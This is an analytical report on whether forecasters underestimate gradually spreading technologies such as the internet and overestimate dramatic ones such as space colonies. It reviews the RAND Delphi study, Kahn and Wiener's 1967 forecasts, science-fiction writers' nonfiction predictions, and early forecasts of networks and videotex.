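# Why forecasters underestimate technologies that spread gradually: the internet, cloud computing and general AI

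## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what new technologies will be able to do, how many people will use them and what will change as a result. People who look back over its record often argue that forecasters underestimate technologies that spread through many small improvements, such as the internet and cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over a network). They also argue that forecasters overestimate spectacular technologies, such as flying cars and cities in space.

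Space colonies and computer networks show the contrast most clearly. In *The Colonization of Space*, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) proposed housing people in pairs of huge rotating cylinders in space. He estimated that a first community of 10,000 could be ready by 1988, and a full-size pair with room for as many as 20 million by 2008. He called these the earliest possible dates and said they depended on work starting soon. In September 2026, the only continuously crewed space stations were China's Tiangong and the International Space Station (Space Daily, *As of September 2026, humanity has two continuously crewed space stations*, 2026). Who Is In Space listed ten people in crews launched between February and July of that year, and only 781 people had ever flown to space as of April. Computer networks joined a few dozen research sites in 1974. The ITU (2026), the United Nations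 agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, now use the internet.

In this report, a *subtle* technology is one that spreads through many small improvements and adoptions, often inside other products, with no single event that marks its arrival. A *dramatic* technology is one whose arrival would be a visible event and is easy to picture, such as a moon base. The economist Tim Harford's version of the claim depends on how easy a technology is to picture. In a talk summarised by Mind the Product, he noted that the makers of *Blade Runner* imagined synthetic humans but still had the characters call one another from payphones. He argued that people thinking about the future go straight to "the most magical technology we can think of". Religion & Liberty Online's *What we get wrong about technology* excerpts a Harford essay on the same theme,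 in which the influential inventions are mostly humble and cheap. A cheap technology isn't necessarily subtle, but it often is, because a cheap component can be built into other products without anyone announcing it.

People decide partly in hindsight whether a technology counts as subtle or dramatic, as O'Neill's space colonies show. Luu's *futurist predictions*, an essay that grades the records of well-known futurists, quotes O'Neill making almost the same complaint as the one described above, that scientists expect too many major breakthroughs and too little from straightforward developments within existing knowledge. But O'Neill thought earlier futurists had underestimated spaceflight, and he went on predicting colonies. His 1974 article assumes only the materials of the 1970s and compares the labour of building the first colony to that of building large bridges, so by his own standard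 the colony was a straightforward development. A reader in 2026 would class it as dramatic, like flying cars, partly because nobody built it.

The mobile phone moved in the opposite direction, from seeming dramatic to seeming gradual. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) revisited a list of expected innovations that the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, had produced in 1967, and was amused to find the mobile phone treated as far-fetched. Today it is a standard example of a technology that spread gradually without people noticing. The definitions above reduce this problem, because they concern how a technology arrives and not whether it succeeds, but they don't remove it.

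### Ways for a forecast to fail

"Underestimated" can mean several things. In the crudest case, the forecaster never mentions the technology. Mind Matters (2020) quotes the journalist Greg Miller on a collection of century-old postcards depicting the future. One shows a couple hailing an aerotaxi, but almost nothing in the collection hints at personal computers or the internet.

A forecaster can also name the right technology but get the date wrong, as O'Neill did if anyone ever builds his colonies. Other forecasts misjudge the scale of a technology's effects. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the science writer Matt Ridley presents this forecast as a warning. Kay, also writing in 1998, thought internet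 shopping "a rather minor novelty" compared with cars, electric power and clean water.

Errors of use are harder to classify. Forecasters at the Hudson Institute correctly predicted that computing would become important and foresaw many of its functions, including fast data processing and real-time banking. But they expected people to use computers through terminals wired to a giant central machine, and missed the cheap personal computer. This kind of error isn't clearly an underestimate or an overestimate, so it can't count for or against a claim about bias unless someone decides how to convert it into an error of scale.

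Omissions have the opposite defect, because leaving out a technology can only count as underestimating it. A critic who looks for omissions will therefore always find underestimation, whether or not forecasters tend to underestimate.

Forecasts also differ in what they are about. A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do, an adoption forecast is about how many people will use it, and an effect forecast is about what will change as a result. Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) uses flying cars to show that a forecast's accuracy can depend on which kind it is. The prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, since engineers had developed some by then, but the prediction that they would be commonplace by 2010 failed. In the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view, people who see a working demonstration often underestimate how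 long adoption will take.

Recorded music visibly went through all the stages. According to Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column on the economics of technology, the MP3 format solved the technical problem of sending songs over a network. Napster, the file-sharing service, then proved that people wanted to get songs that way. But there were no licences or workable means of payment, and the industry took roughly two more decades to reorganise around streaming. An observer during the Napster years could have been right about the capability and the demand but still badly wrong about the effect.

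### Diffusion and Amara's law

The spread of a technology among the people or firms that could use it goes by the name of *diffusion*. Its usual path is an S-curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near a ceiling. The standard formula is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of potential users who have adopted the technology by time t, and K is the ceiling that this fraction eventually approaches. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half of K and grows fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Far below the ceiling, adoption grows roughly like compound interest, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r.

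Suppose that K is 80% and r is 0.3 a year. Twenty years before the midpoint, 0.2% of potential users have the technology. The share rises to about 4% ten years before the midpoint, 40% at the midpoint and 76% ten years after it. Most of the rise happens in the twenty years around the midpoint, after a long period of little visible growth.

K is also very hard to estimate from early data. Suppose a second technology has the same r and also starts at 0.2%, but has a ceiling of only 8%. After five years, adoption is roughly 0.9% for the first technology and 0.8% for the second. A forecaster with only these adoption figures would struggle to tell which one will reach most of the population and which will stay a niche product. Real diffusion is also less regular than the formula, which assumes a fixed ceiling and a symmetrical rise.

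Amara's law, the best-known saying in the field, holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The same arithmetic can produce this pattern. Someone who meets the first technology above at 0.2% and expects it to gain two percentage points a year would forecast about 20% after ten years, find 4%, and conclude that it was all hype. After thirty years, the same forecast gives 60%, but the real figure is 76%. Such a straight-line forecast is only one way of producing the pattern. Ridley's own rough estimate is that expectations are too high over the first ten years, about right at fifteen, and too low over the first twenty.

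Roy Amara headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, for many years. References usually date the saying to 1978, as Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* does, but nobody seems to have found a first publication. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told Ridley that the earliest instance is probably in some report from the 1960s or 1970s. He added that vaguer forms of the idea go back to the early 1900s, and that students of diffusion had known it since Everett Rogers published *Diffusion of Innovations* in the early 1960s. Farnam Street's *Gates’ Law* discusses a close variant attributed to Bill Gates and says it is unclear who wrote it first.

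An earlier version certainly exists in print. J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist and early advocate of computer networks, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overestimate what can be done in a year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Futility Closet quotes his sentence alongside Amara's. Licklider called it "a modern maxim", so he was evidently repeating a saying already in circulation.

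Amara's law is easy to confuse with the claim about subtle and dramatic technologies, and writers often cite one in support of the other. The law compares short-run and long-run expectations for a single technology, whereas the claim compares expectations for different kinds of technology. Evidence that investors expected too much of the internet in 1999 and too little of it for 2020 supports Amara's law, but it doesn't show whether forecasters underestimate the internet relative to space travel. Applied to space colonies, the law would suggest that O'Neill's readers expected too much by 1988 and that people today expect too little. The two-part claim does not predict that dramatic technologies will eventually exceed expectations. The law is also harder to refute because it gives no date for the end of the short run, so a believer can always reply that the long run has yet to begin.

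A *general-purpose technology* is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Inventors had perfected the light bulb, the dynamo, the turbine and the motor by 1885, Ridley notes, yet electricity began to transform factories only in the early decades of the twentieth century. General-purpose technologies tend to be subtle, since much of their effect comes through what other people build on them. But "general-purpose" describes how widely a technology is used, while "subtle" describes how it arrives.

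*General AI*, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. It would be a dramatic technology if a single system passed a recognisable threshold on a particular day, and a subtle one if it arrived as a long run of better features in software that offices already use. Two forecasters who picture its arrival differently may give the same date and mean different things by it.

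### What would count as evidence

A list of technologies that failed, like flying cars, and ones that forecasters overlooked, like the internet, proves little because whoever compiles it already knows how things turned out. Choosing cases this way can create a false pattern, called a selection effect. A proper test would start from forecasts written down before the outcome, include both kinds of technology and score all the forecasts by the same rule.

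Mullins's study of long-term forecasts shows what this involves in practice. Her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They kept the 761 that looked at least ten years ahead and were specific enough to assess, and could verify the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast of a dated event as a success if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. O'Neill's article was not in the sample, but under this rule his fourteen-year forecast of a colony in 1988 would have had a margin of about four years each way. A colony built between 1984 and 1992 would have counted as a success. The window for his 2008 forecast would have ended in 2018.

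Mullins's signed temporal forecast error, which is the year an event happened minus the year forecast, is the more useful measure for testing a claim about bias. If someone predicts a technology for 1990 and it appears in 1987, the error is −3. If the two-part claim is right, errors should be mostly negative for subtle technologies and mostly positive for dramatic ones. Mullins also recorded how far a forecast had come true by its date, which helps to measure errors of scale. For example, a prediction of 40% efficiency for solar cells counts as partly realised if the cells reach 36%.

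An event that has not happened has no date, so the date measure cannot give its forecast a signed error. Averaging the errors only over forecasts that came true therefore leaves out the worst overestimates, which are needed to test the claim. A fair test would have to count the unrealised forecasts separately or enter each at its minimum error, which for O'Neill's first colony was 38 years in 2026 and is still growing.

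Scoring old forecasts misses omissions, because the postcard artists left no forecast of the internet to score. To find omissions, a researcher would have to list the technologies that later mattered, using a measure fixed in advance such as users or spending, and then search the old documents for each one. The list would need to include dramatic technologies that did arrive, such as the moon landing, and the sample of forecasts would need to include subtle technologies that never caught on.

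The result of a test also depends on who judges the forecasts. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned Mullins's study, looked at how an expert panel had rated an older set of technology forecasts and found that the panelists differed greatly over how many had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers. With looser wording, two honest judges could reach opposite conclusions about bias from the same list. Sorting technologies into subtle and dramatic needs clear criteria too. The best one available is probably how the forecasters themselves described a technology, which would put the pocket phone of 1967 among the dramatic ones.

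The choice of forecasters also matters. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people by their results. When all of them did badly, he added some better predictors from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison.

A clean set of scores would support the claim if subtle technologies arrived earlier or grew larger than forecast, while dramatic ones arrived late or not at all. If both kinds arrived late, the forecasters were simply too optimistic. If dramatic technologies arrived late but subtle ones were sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated, the scores would support only the half of the claim about dramatic technologies.

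## What forecasters of the 1960s expected by 2000

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force, asked experts to predict when new technologies would arrive over the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) contains their answers. The experts dated Moon bases and office computers in the same way, long before anyone knew the outcomes, so the study is a good first test of the claim about subtle and dramatic technologies.

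### How RAND collected its forecasts

RAND's researchers distrusted committees, where the loudest member can win and people hesitate to abandon an opinion they have stated publicly. They developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires anonymously and never meet. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, explained the steps with a question about when a machine would score above 150 on a standard IQ test. After the first round, the organisers sent everyone the median answer and the range that held the middle half of the answers. Anyone whose revised date fell outside that range had to give a reason. The organisers circulated those reasons in the third round and the objections to them in the fourth. The final median was 1990, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1985 and 2000.

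RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) lists the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke among the participants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, so a typical forecast date in the study reflects the views of about fifteen people.

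For most items, each expert gave the year by which an event had a 50% chance of having happened, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median year. If the panels were well *calibrated*, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the predicted events happened, about half of the events should have happened by their median dates, and the rest later or never. Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. The science panel's median for controlled fusion power was 1986, 22 years ahead, which implies 90% confidence by about 2004.

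The experts disagreed more about distant events. If the median was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years away. For an event with a median date of 2000, that meant a range from 1988 to 2024.

The wording of the questions may have affected the forecasts as much as the panel's expertise did. The science panel's first median forecast for the popular use of personality-control drugs was 2050. The organisers reworded the item between rounds, and the median fell to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they couldn't tell what had caused the change.

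### Space, medicine and automation

The medians below come from the science and space panels.

| Forecast | Median year (middle half of answers) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | The Intelsat network reached global coverage in 1969 |
| Simple, cheap fertility control, such as a pill | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill had been on sale in the US since 1960 |
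| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Forecasts improved gradually, with no clear date |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion power station by 2026 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 (1980–2020) | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |
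| Commercial transport by ballistic rocket | 2000 (1985–never) | No service by 2026 |

The space panel was accurate over the first few years. It placed a crewed Moon landing between events it dated to 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. It also expected a reusable orbiting spacecraft before 1984, and the Space Shuttle first flew in 1981. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space experts agreed closely about the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the existing programme's firm timetable.

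Beyond that timetable, the panel did badly. It expected a permanent ten-person lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars by 2000. It also expected the Mars landing to come before small unmanned probes left the solar system. NASA launched one such probe, Pioneer 10, in 1972, and it passed the orbit of Neptune in 1983. The experts probably misjudged politics more than engineering, by assuming that governments would keep funding spaceflight at the rate of the 1960s.

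The medical forecasts had mixed results. Forecasters expected organ transplants and artificial organs to be common practice by 1984, and some hereditary defects to be correctable by 2000. Looking back, Gordon counts both forecasts as on target, along with those for oral contraceptives and drugs that act on the mind. He lists general immunisation among the big misses, along with fusion power, weather control and the Mars landing.

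Gordon's verdict is generous, partly because he ignores the dates. Both he and *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own review of the study, count automated language translation as a success. But the science panel expected it between 1971 and 1975, decades before most people had a useful translation program. Under the 30% rule that Mullins used, a forecast made nine years ahead can be off by about three years in either direction, so this one would have failed.

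The automation panel's forecasts are the most useful for assessing the claim about subtle technologies. Its members expected that between 1974 and 1979 shops would have direct links to banks for checking credit, and libraries would look up and copy documents automatically. They expected electronic newspapers printed in the home no earlier than 1990, while the space panel expected people on Mars no later than 1990. Newspapers did begin to reach homes electronically in the 1990s, though mostly on screens, so only the Mars date was badly wrong. The two dates therefore don't clearly show that forecasters favored spaceships over networks.

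The same panel overestimated how much and how soon computers would affect employment. It expected the automation of office work and services to displace 25% of the existing workforce, also between 1974 and 1979. A third of its members thought that social upheaval would follow. Gordon and Helmer warned that only the ablest people might be needed to run an automated economy. Computers did spread gradually through offices, but nothing like this happened to employment in the 1970s.

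Population fits the claim better, although it isn't a technology. The panel's median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual population was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was also well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. Bauman notes that by 2020 the population had nearly reached the 8 billion forecast for 2100.

RAND's questions suited dramatic technologies. The science panel was asked to name major inventions and breakthroughs, then give a date for each. Gordon and Helmer later considered it a mistake to have sometimes asked for a specific date for a gradual development. For such developments, they had told the panel to give the date when the effect on society would "no longer be negligible". That date marks the bottom of an S-curve and doesn't indicate how high the curve will go.

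### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Kay came across the pocket phone in these Hudson Institute forecasts.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assembled eight experts from industry and universities to judge the list. Each judge scored every forecast separately on a five-point scale:

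1. a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. a good prediction that had come true
3. something that might still happen
4. just wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. By this standard, about 45% were accurate.

That standard is fairly strict. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, even though nearly all of them think it came true. The scale also gives a remarkable success a better score than an ordinary one, so it mixes impressiveness with truth. Open Philanthropy noted that these judges disagreed widely, so the 45% is a rough figure.

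The four best-rated forecasts were cheap, high-capacity communication at every scale from local to worldwide, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for purposes such as mining and excavation, and an inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

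About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate. The figure was about 50% or less in each of Albright's other eight fields, which were aerospace, infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle.

Albright attributes the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computer and communication components were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Lower costs let more people experiment and learn, and their work helped sustain the trend. Forecasters could extend these trends to work out what would become affordable, which was much harder to do for hibernation.

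### How confident were they?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each of the 100 innovations they listed, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that they were hugely overconfident. If they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive and about 45 did, they did much worse than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

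The sentence could also mean only that 90% to 95% of the items had a good chance, where "a good chance" might be anything from 65% to 90%. Muehlhauser rejects this reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those are odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If every innovation on the main list was more likely than every innovation on the second, each of the 100 had a probability above 83%, and Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 successes.

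I put more weight on the size of the gap than on the exact threshold, since "give or take a factor of five" doesn't sound like a careful boundary. Even a forecaster who gave each item a 65% chance would have expected 65 successes. Kahn and Wiener said they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser finds it more natural to read hundreds of their statements as predictions.

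It is unclear how much skill the forecasts took because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody in 1967 asked a comparable group of experts to put probabilities on the same 100 items. Some of the computing forecasts may have seemed obvious to informed people at the time.

### Did they underestimate computing?

Albright's results count against the claim that forecasters overlook subtle technologies. If they do, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication should have been among their least accurate, but they were the most accurate by a wide margin. The results fit better with the other half of the claim, that forecasters overestimate dramatic technologies, since Kahn and Wiener did expect too much from several of them.

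However, a list of predicted innovations like Kahn and Wiener's exposes overestimates much better than underestimates. A prediction is marked wrong if the innovation never arrives, but not if it becomes far more important than Kahn and Wiener imagined. "Pervasive business use of computers" would have been just as true whether every large company owned one mainframe or every desk had a computer. The judges also could not mark Kahn and Wiener down for anything they had left out.

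Kay tried to fill this gap by reviewing the Hudson Institute forecasts. He found that very little had happened outside electronics. There were no personal flying platforms, undersea colonies or artificial moons to light cities at night. He concluded that someone who projected past rates of progress forward from 1966 would have expected too much in materials, transport, medicines and everyday life, and too little only in electronics, where the institute's forecasters missed the cheap personal computer. Kay gives no scores and chose his examples knowing the outcome, but his account is consistent with Albright's, because a forecaster can be right about most of the items in a field and still underestimate how far the field as a whole will advance.

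RAND's questionnaires include ideas that were left out of the published forecast. The second questionnaire to the automation panel listed personal pocket-size computers and a permanent telephone number for each individual, so at least one person involved in the study had thought of something like a smartphone. Neither idea is among the 25 developments in the panel's final results, which do include automated voting and a universal language that would evolve from automated communication. Gordon and Helmer explain that they dropped some questions that seemed relatively unimportant when the first answers diverged widely. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a related criticism of Delphi studies, that the search for consensus can suppress valuable information.

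Time's essay *The Futurists*, which discussed the RAND study, reported that the media theorist Marshall McLuhan had suggested many people would work from home by telecommunication. It also described rockets that would carry passengers anywhere on Earth in 40 minutes. Some forecasters had begun to imagine computer networks.

Forecasts in popular magazines have a worse record. For *Technological predictions*, Dan Wang read a collection of forecasts that *Popular Mechanics* published between 1903 and 1970. He found that most of those made before 1950 had come true, but most of the later ones had not, except in communications. The failures include a two-person helicopter that could land on a lawn, promised in 1951, and flour made from sawdust. In 1938 the magazine described newspapers delivered by radio to a machine in the home, but Wang found that its writers did not foresee mobile phones, the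 internet or software in its present form.

Wang acknowledges the limits of this evidence. The collection is a picture book compiled by the science-fiction writer Greg Benford, and an editor who wants to entertain will favour predictions that look odd today. Whether forecasters seem to have missed a technology also depends on which forecasts the critic reads. The mobile phone, for example, was missing from the magazine predictions that Wang read, but the Hudson Institute had listed two-way pocket phones in 1967.

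Wang also wonders whether many of the failed predictions depended on the very cheap nuclear energy that people expected in the 1950s. The engineer J. Storrs Hall has developed this explanation at length. A personal helicopter needs a lot of energy per passenger, whereas engineers could make computers far more powerful without a proportional increase in electricity use.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

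Studies of famous futurists risk including only those whose best guesses came true. The risk is smaller with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for fiction. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) assesses only their nonfiction. The selection still isn't perfectly neutral, because a novelist whose imagined future soon looked silly might not have stayed famous.

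Leech's team at the firm Arb Research gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. They searched the text with software and by hand, and contractors helped score the hundreds of predictions they found. The team also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Leech concluded that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

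Asimov was probably better than Heinlein by more than their success rates of 50% and 35% suggest, because some of his correct predictions were detailed and surprising. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to see callers, study documents and photographs, and read passages from books. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were close to certain, such as his prediction that nobody would have invented time travel.

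Readers disputed several of the scores, and Arb offered to pay for corrections. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, interpreting it as a prediction about travel for ordinary people. A reader objected that Heinlein might have meant any space travel, which would make the prediction a good one, since Sputnik launched eight years later. The researcher who had collected the data replied that the passage was about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon. Heinlein also predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this correct, but changed it to ambiguous when the same reader pointed out that no central computer flies the planes.

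Asimov's prediction that laser beams would carry communications caused a similar argument. One reader wanted to give him credit for fibre-optic cables, but the researcher thought he had meant beams sent through open space in place of radio. Such disputes arise over both dramatic and subtle technologies. A generous judge can count Sputnik as fulfilling a prediction of retirement homes on the moon, or fibre-optic cables as fulfilling Asimov's.

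Many of Asimov's other predictions for 2014 were half right. Scientific American identified a group of technologies that had become feasible but not commonplace. Asimov expected moving pavements in city centres, for example, but people built them in airports instead. He also thought glowing wall panels would make windows almost obsolete. In these cases he correctly predicted what would become possible but overestimated how widely people would adopt it.

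The overall hit rates combine every subject, so they can't show whether the three writers judged computers better than rockets. They also aren't fully independent of the RAND results, because Asimov and Clarke both took part in that study. Arb left out Clarke's fiction. A story from 1961 has intercontinental hypersonic airliners in the 1970s, but in his novel *Childhood's End* a character in the twenty-first century has to visit a specialised library to look up a star's catalogue number. Clarke may have written that scene to serve the plot, so it is weak evidence of what he expected from computers.

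## Forecasts of the internet, from the 1960s to the dot-com crash

Computer scientists described something close to the internet before its first link existed, and by the early 1980s forecasters were estimating when it would arrive and how many households would use it. Popular magazines did miss it, as Wang found, and people often cite it as the subtle technology that nobody saw coming.

### Licklider, Taylor and Baran

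In 1968 about a thousand people, in perhaps half a dozen places, shared large computers through terminals, and each group could reach only its own computer. Licklider and Taylor (1968), in *The Computer as a Communication Device*, proposed connecting these computers. Robert Taylor ran the computing office of ARPA, the American military research agency that would soon fund such a network. He and Licklider wanted a small "message processor" beside each large computer. The processors would pass short messages to one another over telephone lines, check them for errors and resend any that arrived damaged. Because the processors would all be alike, the large computers could be of different kinds. Licklider and Taylor expected the result to grow into a "network of networks".

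Licklider and Taylor thought the first networks would need at least two years to reach a significant level of experimental activity. Working systems might reach critical size in as little as six years, "if everyone got ...". They estimated that an hour online would cost about $16, including $5 for processing and $3 for transmission. The cost of processing had been halving at least every two years, so three more halvings would bring it below 65 cents by 1974. But the price of transmission was falling so slowly that they expected it to become the largest cost, and they called this the strongest damper on their hopes.

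The first date was about right, because ARPA's network, the ARPANET, connected four sites by the end of 1969. The second was far too early, since the ARPANET still had fewer than 300 host computers in 1982, according to Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world*.

Their predictions about what people would do online were more accurate. They expected communities based on common interests instead of common location, along with encyclopedias, tax advice and event listings on request. They asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right. They also thought, wrongly, that people would seldom travel purely for business. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko observes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that forecasters have mistakenly expected communication to replace travel for about two centuries, although the two tend to grow together.

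Others shared this vision. In 1970 the computer scientist John McCarthy told a conference in Bordeaux that visionaries had "often proposed" home terminals with a keyboard and a screen. He annotated the published paper (McCarthy, 1972) some thirty years later and claimed "quite a few prophet points" for it, though some of the improvements he had wanted were still to come.

Paul Baran had more right than most people to make forecasts about networks. At RAND in the early 1960s he had worked out packet switching, in which a network breaks messages into small blocks and sends each one separately. By 1970 he was at the Institute for the Future, the organisation that Roy Amara later headed. There he and Andrew Lipinski asked a Delphi panel about 30 services that a two-way line might bring into the home. Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand*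 (1979) reproduces the whole list. It includes:

- a "dedicated newspaper" whose contents the reader chooses in advance
- shopping from an interactive catalogue, with prices and delivery times
- plays and films from a video library
- office work done at home over a video link
- restaurant menus, prices and reservations

The Institute for the Future's *Forecasting the Internet* compares the dedicated newspaper to the news feed readers of the 2000s, which is fair. But the list has a large gap, because nobody at home publishes anything in any of its 30 descriptions. People order, read, study and watch what others supply, and they exchange messages.

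Baran published the market estimate in *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975). He expected the industry to start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. But the survey was already four years old, and in the paper's second part, subtitled "Impasse", he reported that hardly anything had happened since. He thought that companies were developing dead-end systems and that the government might have to help set common standards. Services could arrive in the late 1970s or the mid-1980s with that help, but he warned that the delay could otherwise last many years.

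In 1970, Hough had helped compile a list of some 400 possible computer and communication services. In 1979, Roger W. Hough and Associates found that businesses had adopted a great many of the services meant for them, but households had still adopted virtually none of theirs, apart from burglar and fire alarms and a few kinds of telephone banking. Hough's team thought this was because nearly all the ideas came from suppliers who knew what they could build, and because the technical experts on a Delphi panel had no special knowledge of what families would pay for. In the terms used earlier, Baran's panel had expertise in capability but was forecasting adoption.

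### Teletext and videotex

Around 1980, people expected home information services to show text on a television screen. *Teletext* was one-way. A broadcaster sent out a fixed set of pages and the viewer picked one. *Videotex* was two-way, over a telephone line or cable, so a subscriber could also send messages, shop or bank. According to American Journalism Review, personal computer users already had online services such as CompuServe, but nearly everyone thought the television would be the display of the future.

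In 1980 engineers at NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, said it was unclear how far the public would accept such services. The Institute for the Future was more confident. Its 1982 report for the National Science Foundation, *Teletext and Videotex in the United States* by Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues, estimated how many households would use each system. Walton's *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (1982) gives the teletext estimate, and Poynter (2011) reprints much of a *New York Times* story that gives the videotex estimate. A third figure, for two-way cable, comes from Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982). Carey's *The Market for New Residential Services* (1991) compares several companies' own forecasts with the number of subscribers at the end of 1990.

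A decade later, telephone and cable companies hoped interactive television would succeed. Elon University has preserved a forecast by the telephone company GTE, whose service let viewers play along with game shows and guess the next play in a football game.

| Forecast for US households | Expected by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Teletext in close to 40% (Walton) | Early 1990s | Teletext never became common |
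| Two-way cable in 10 million, up from 60,000 in 1981 (Library Systems Newsletter) | 1990 | About 1 million had videotex over any kind of line |
| Videotex in 4 to 25 million (Carey) | 1990 | About 1 million |
| Two-way videotex in 40% (Poynter) | 2000 | Almost none had videotex, but 41.5% had the internet |
| Interactive television in up to 60% (Elon University) | 2003 | GTE's kind of service never caught on, but about 55% had the internet |

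The internet figures, from Census Bureau surveys in August 2000 and October 2003, are very close to the last two forecasts, although neither forecast was about the internet. The 1982 estimate would be a complete failure if judged as a claim about videotex, but one of the best long-range adoption forecasts on record if judged as a claim about two-way information services in the home. The wording doesn't support so generous a reading, but that reading does show that Tydeman's team hadn't underestimated the demand.

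The forecasts for 1990 were too high even by the more generous measure. One million subscribers was about 1% of American households, and the lowest company forecast was four times that. The share then doubled between five and six times in a decade, from 1% to 41.5%, with most of the doublings after 1993. Someone who checked the 1982 forecast halfway through its term would have dismissed it.

Pew Research Center reviewed the 1982 report's other predictions and found many that sound familiar. Tydeman's team expected people to work from home outside fixed hours, read personalized news and play music on demand. They warned that the systems would send a stream of information about people's habits out of their homes. They also thought electronic voting might end the two-party system, with networks of voters backing perhaps hundreds of slates of candidates.

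The forecasters' main mistake was about who would run the service. In a videotex system, a single company owned the central computer, decided which publishers could put pages on it and usually dictated which terminal customers used. Viewtron, which the newspaper group Knight-Ridder and AT&T launched in Florida in 1983, needed a special terminal priced at about $900. The publisher Times Mirror opened a rival called Gateway in 1984, and both had closed by the end of 1986. Any network could join the internet by following the published rules for exchanging data. Once the web appeared in the early 1990s, anyone with a connected computer could put up pages without asking an operator.

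That difference mattered because operators guessed badly about what people wanted. Carey concluded from the trials of the 1980s that consumers wanted to send messages, be entertained and look up brief facts such as the weather and sports scores. Most services had instead offered vast amounts of information, and most had failed. Prestel, the British videotex system, had already found by 1979 that games earned the most and encyclopedic information far less. On a closed system, somebody had to notice such a mistake and persuade the company to correct it. An open network let thousands of people try services at their own expense, so its success depended much less on any one guess. The economist Shane Greenstein argues that this made the commercial internet's course almost impossible to foresee.

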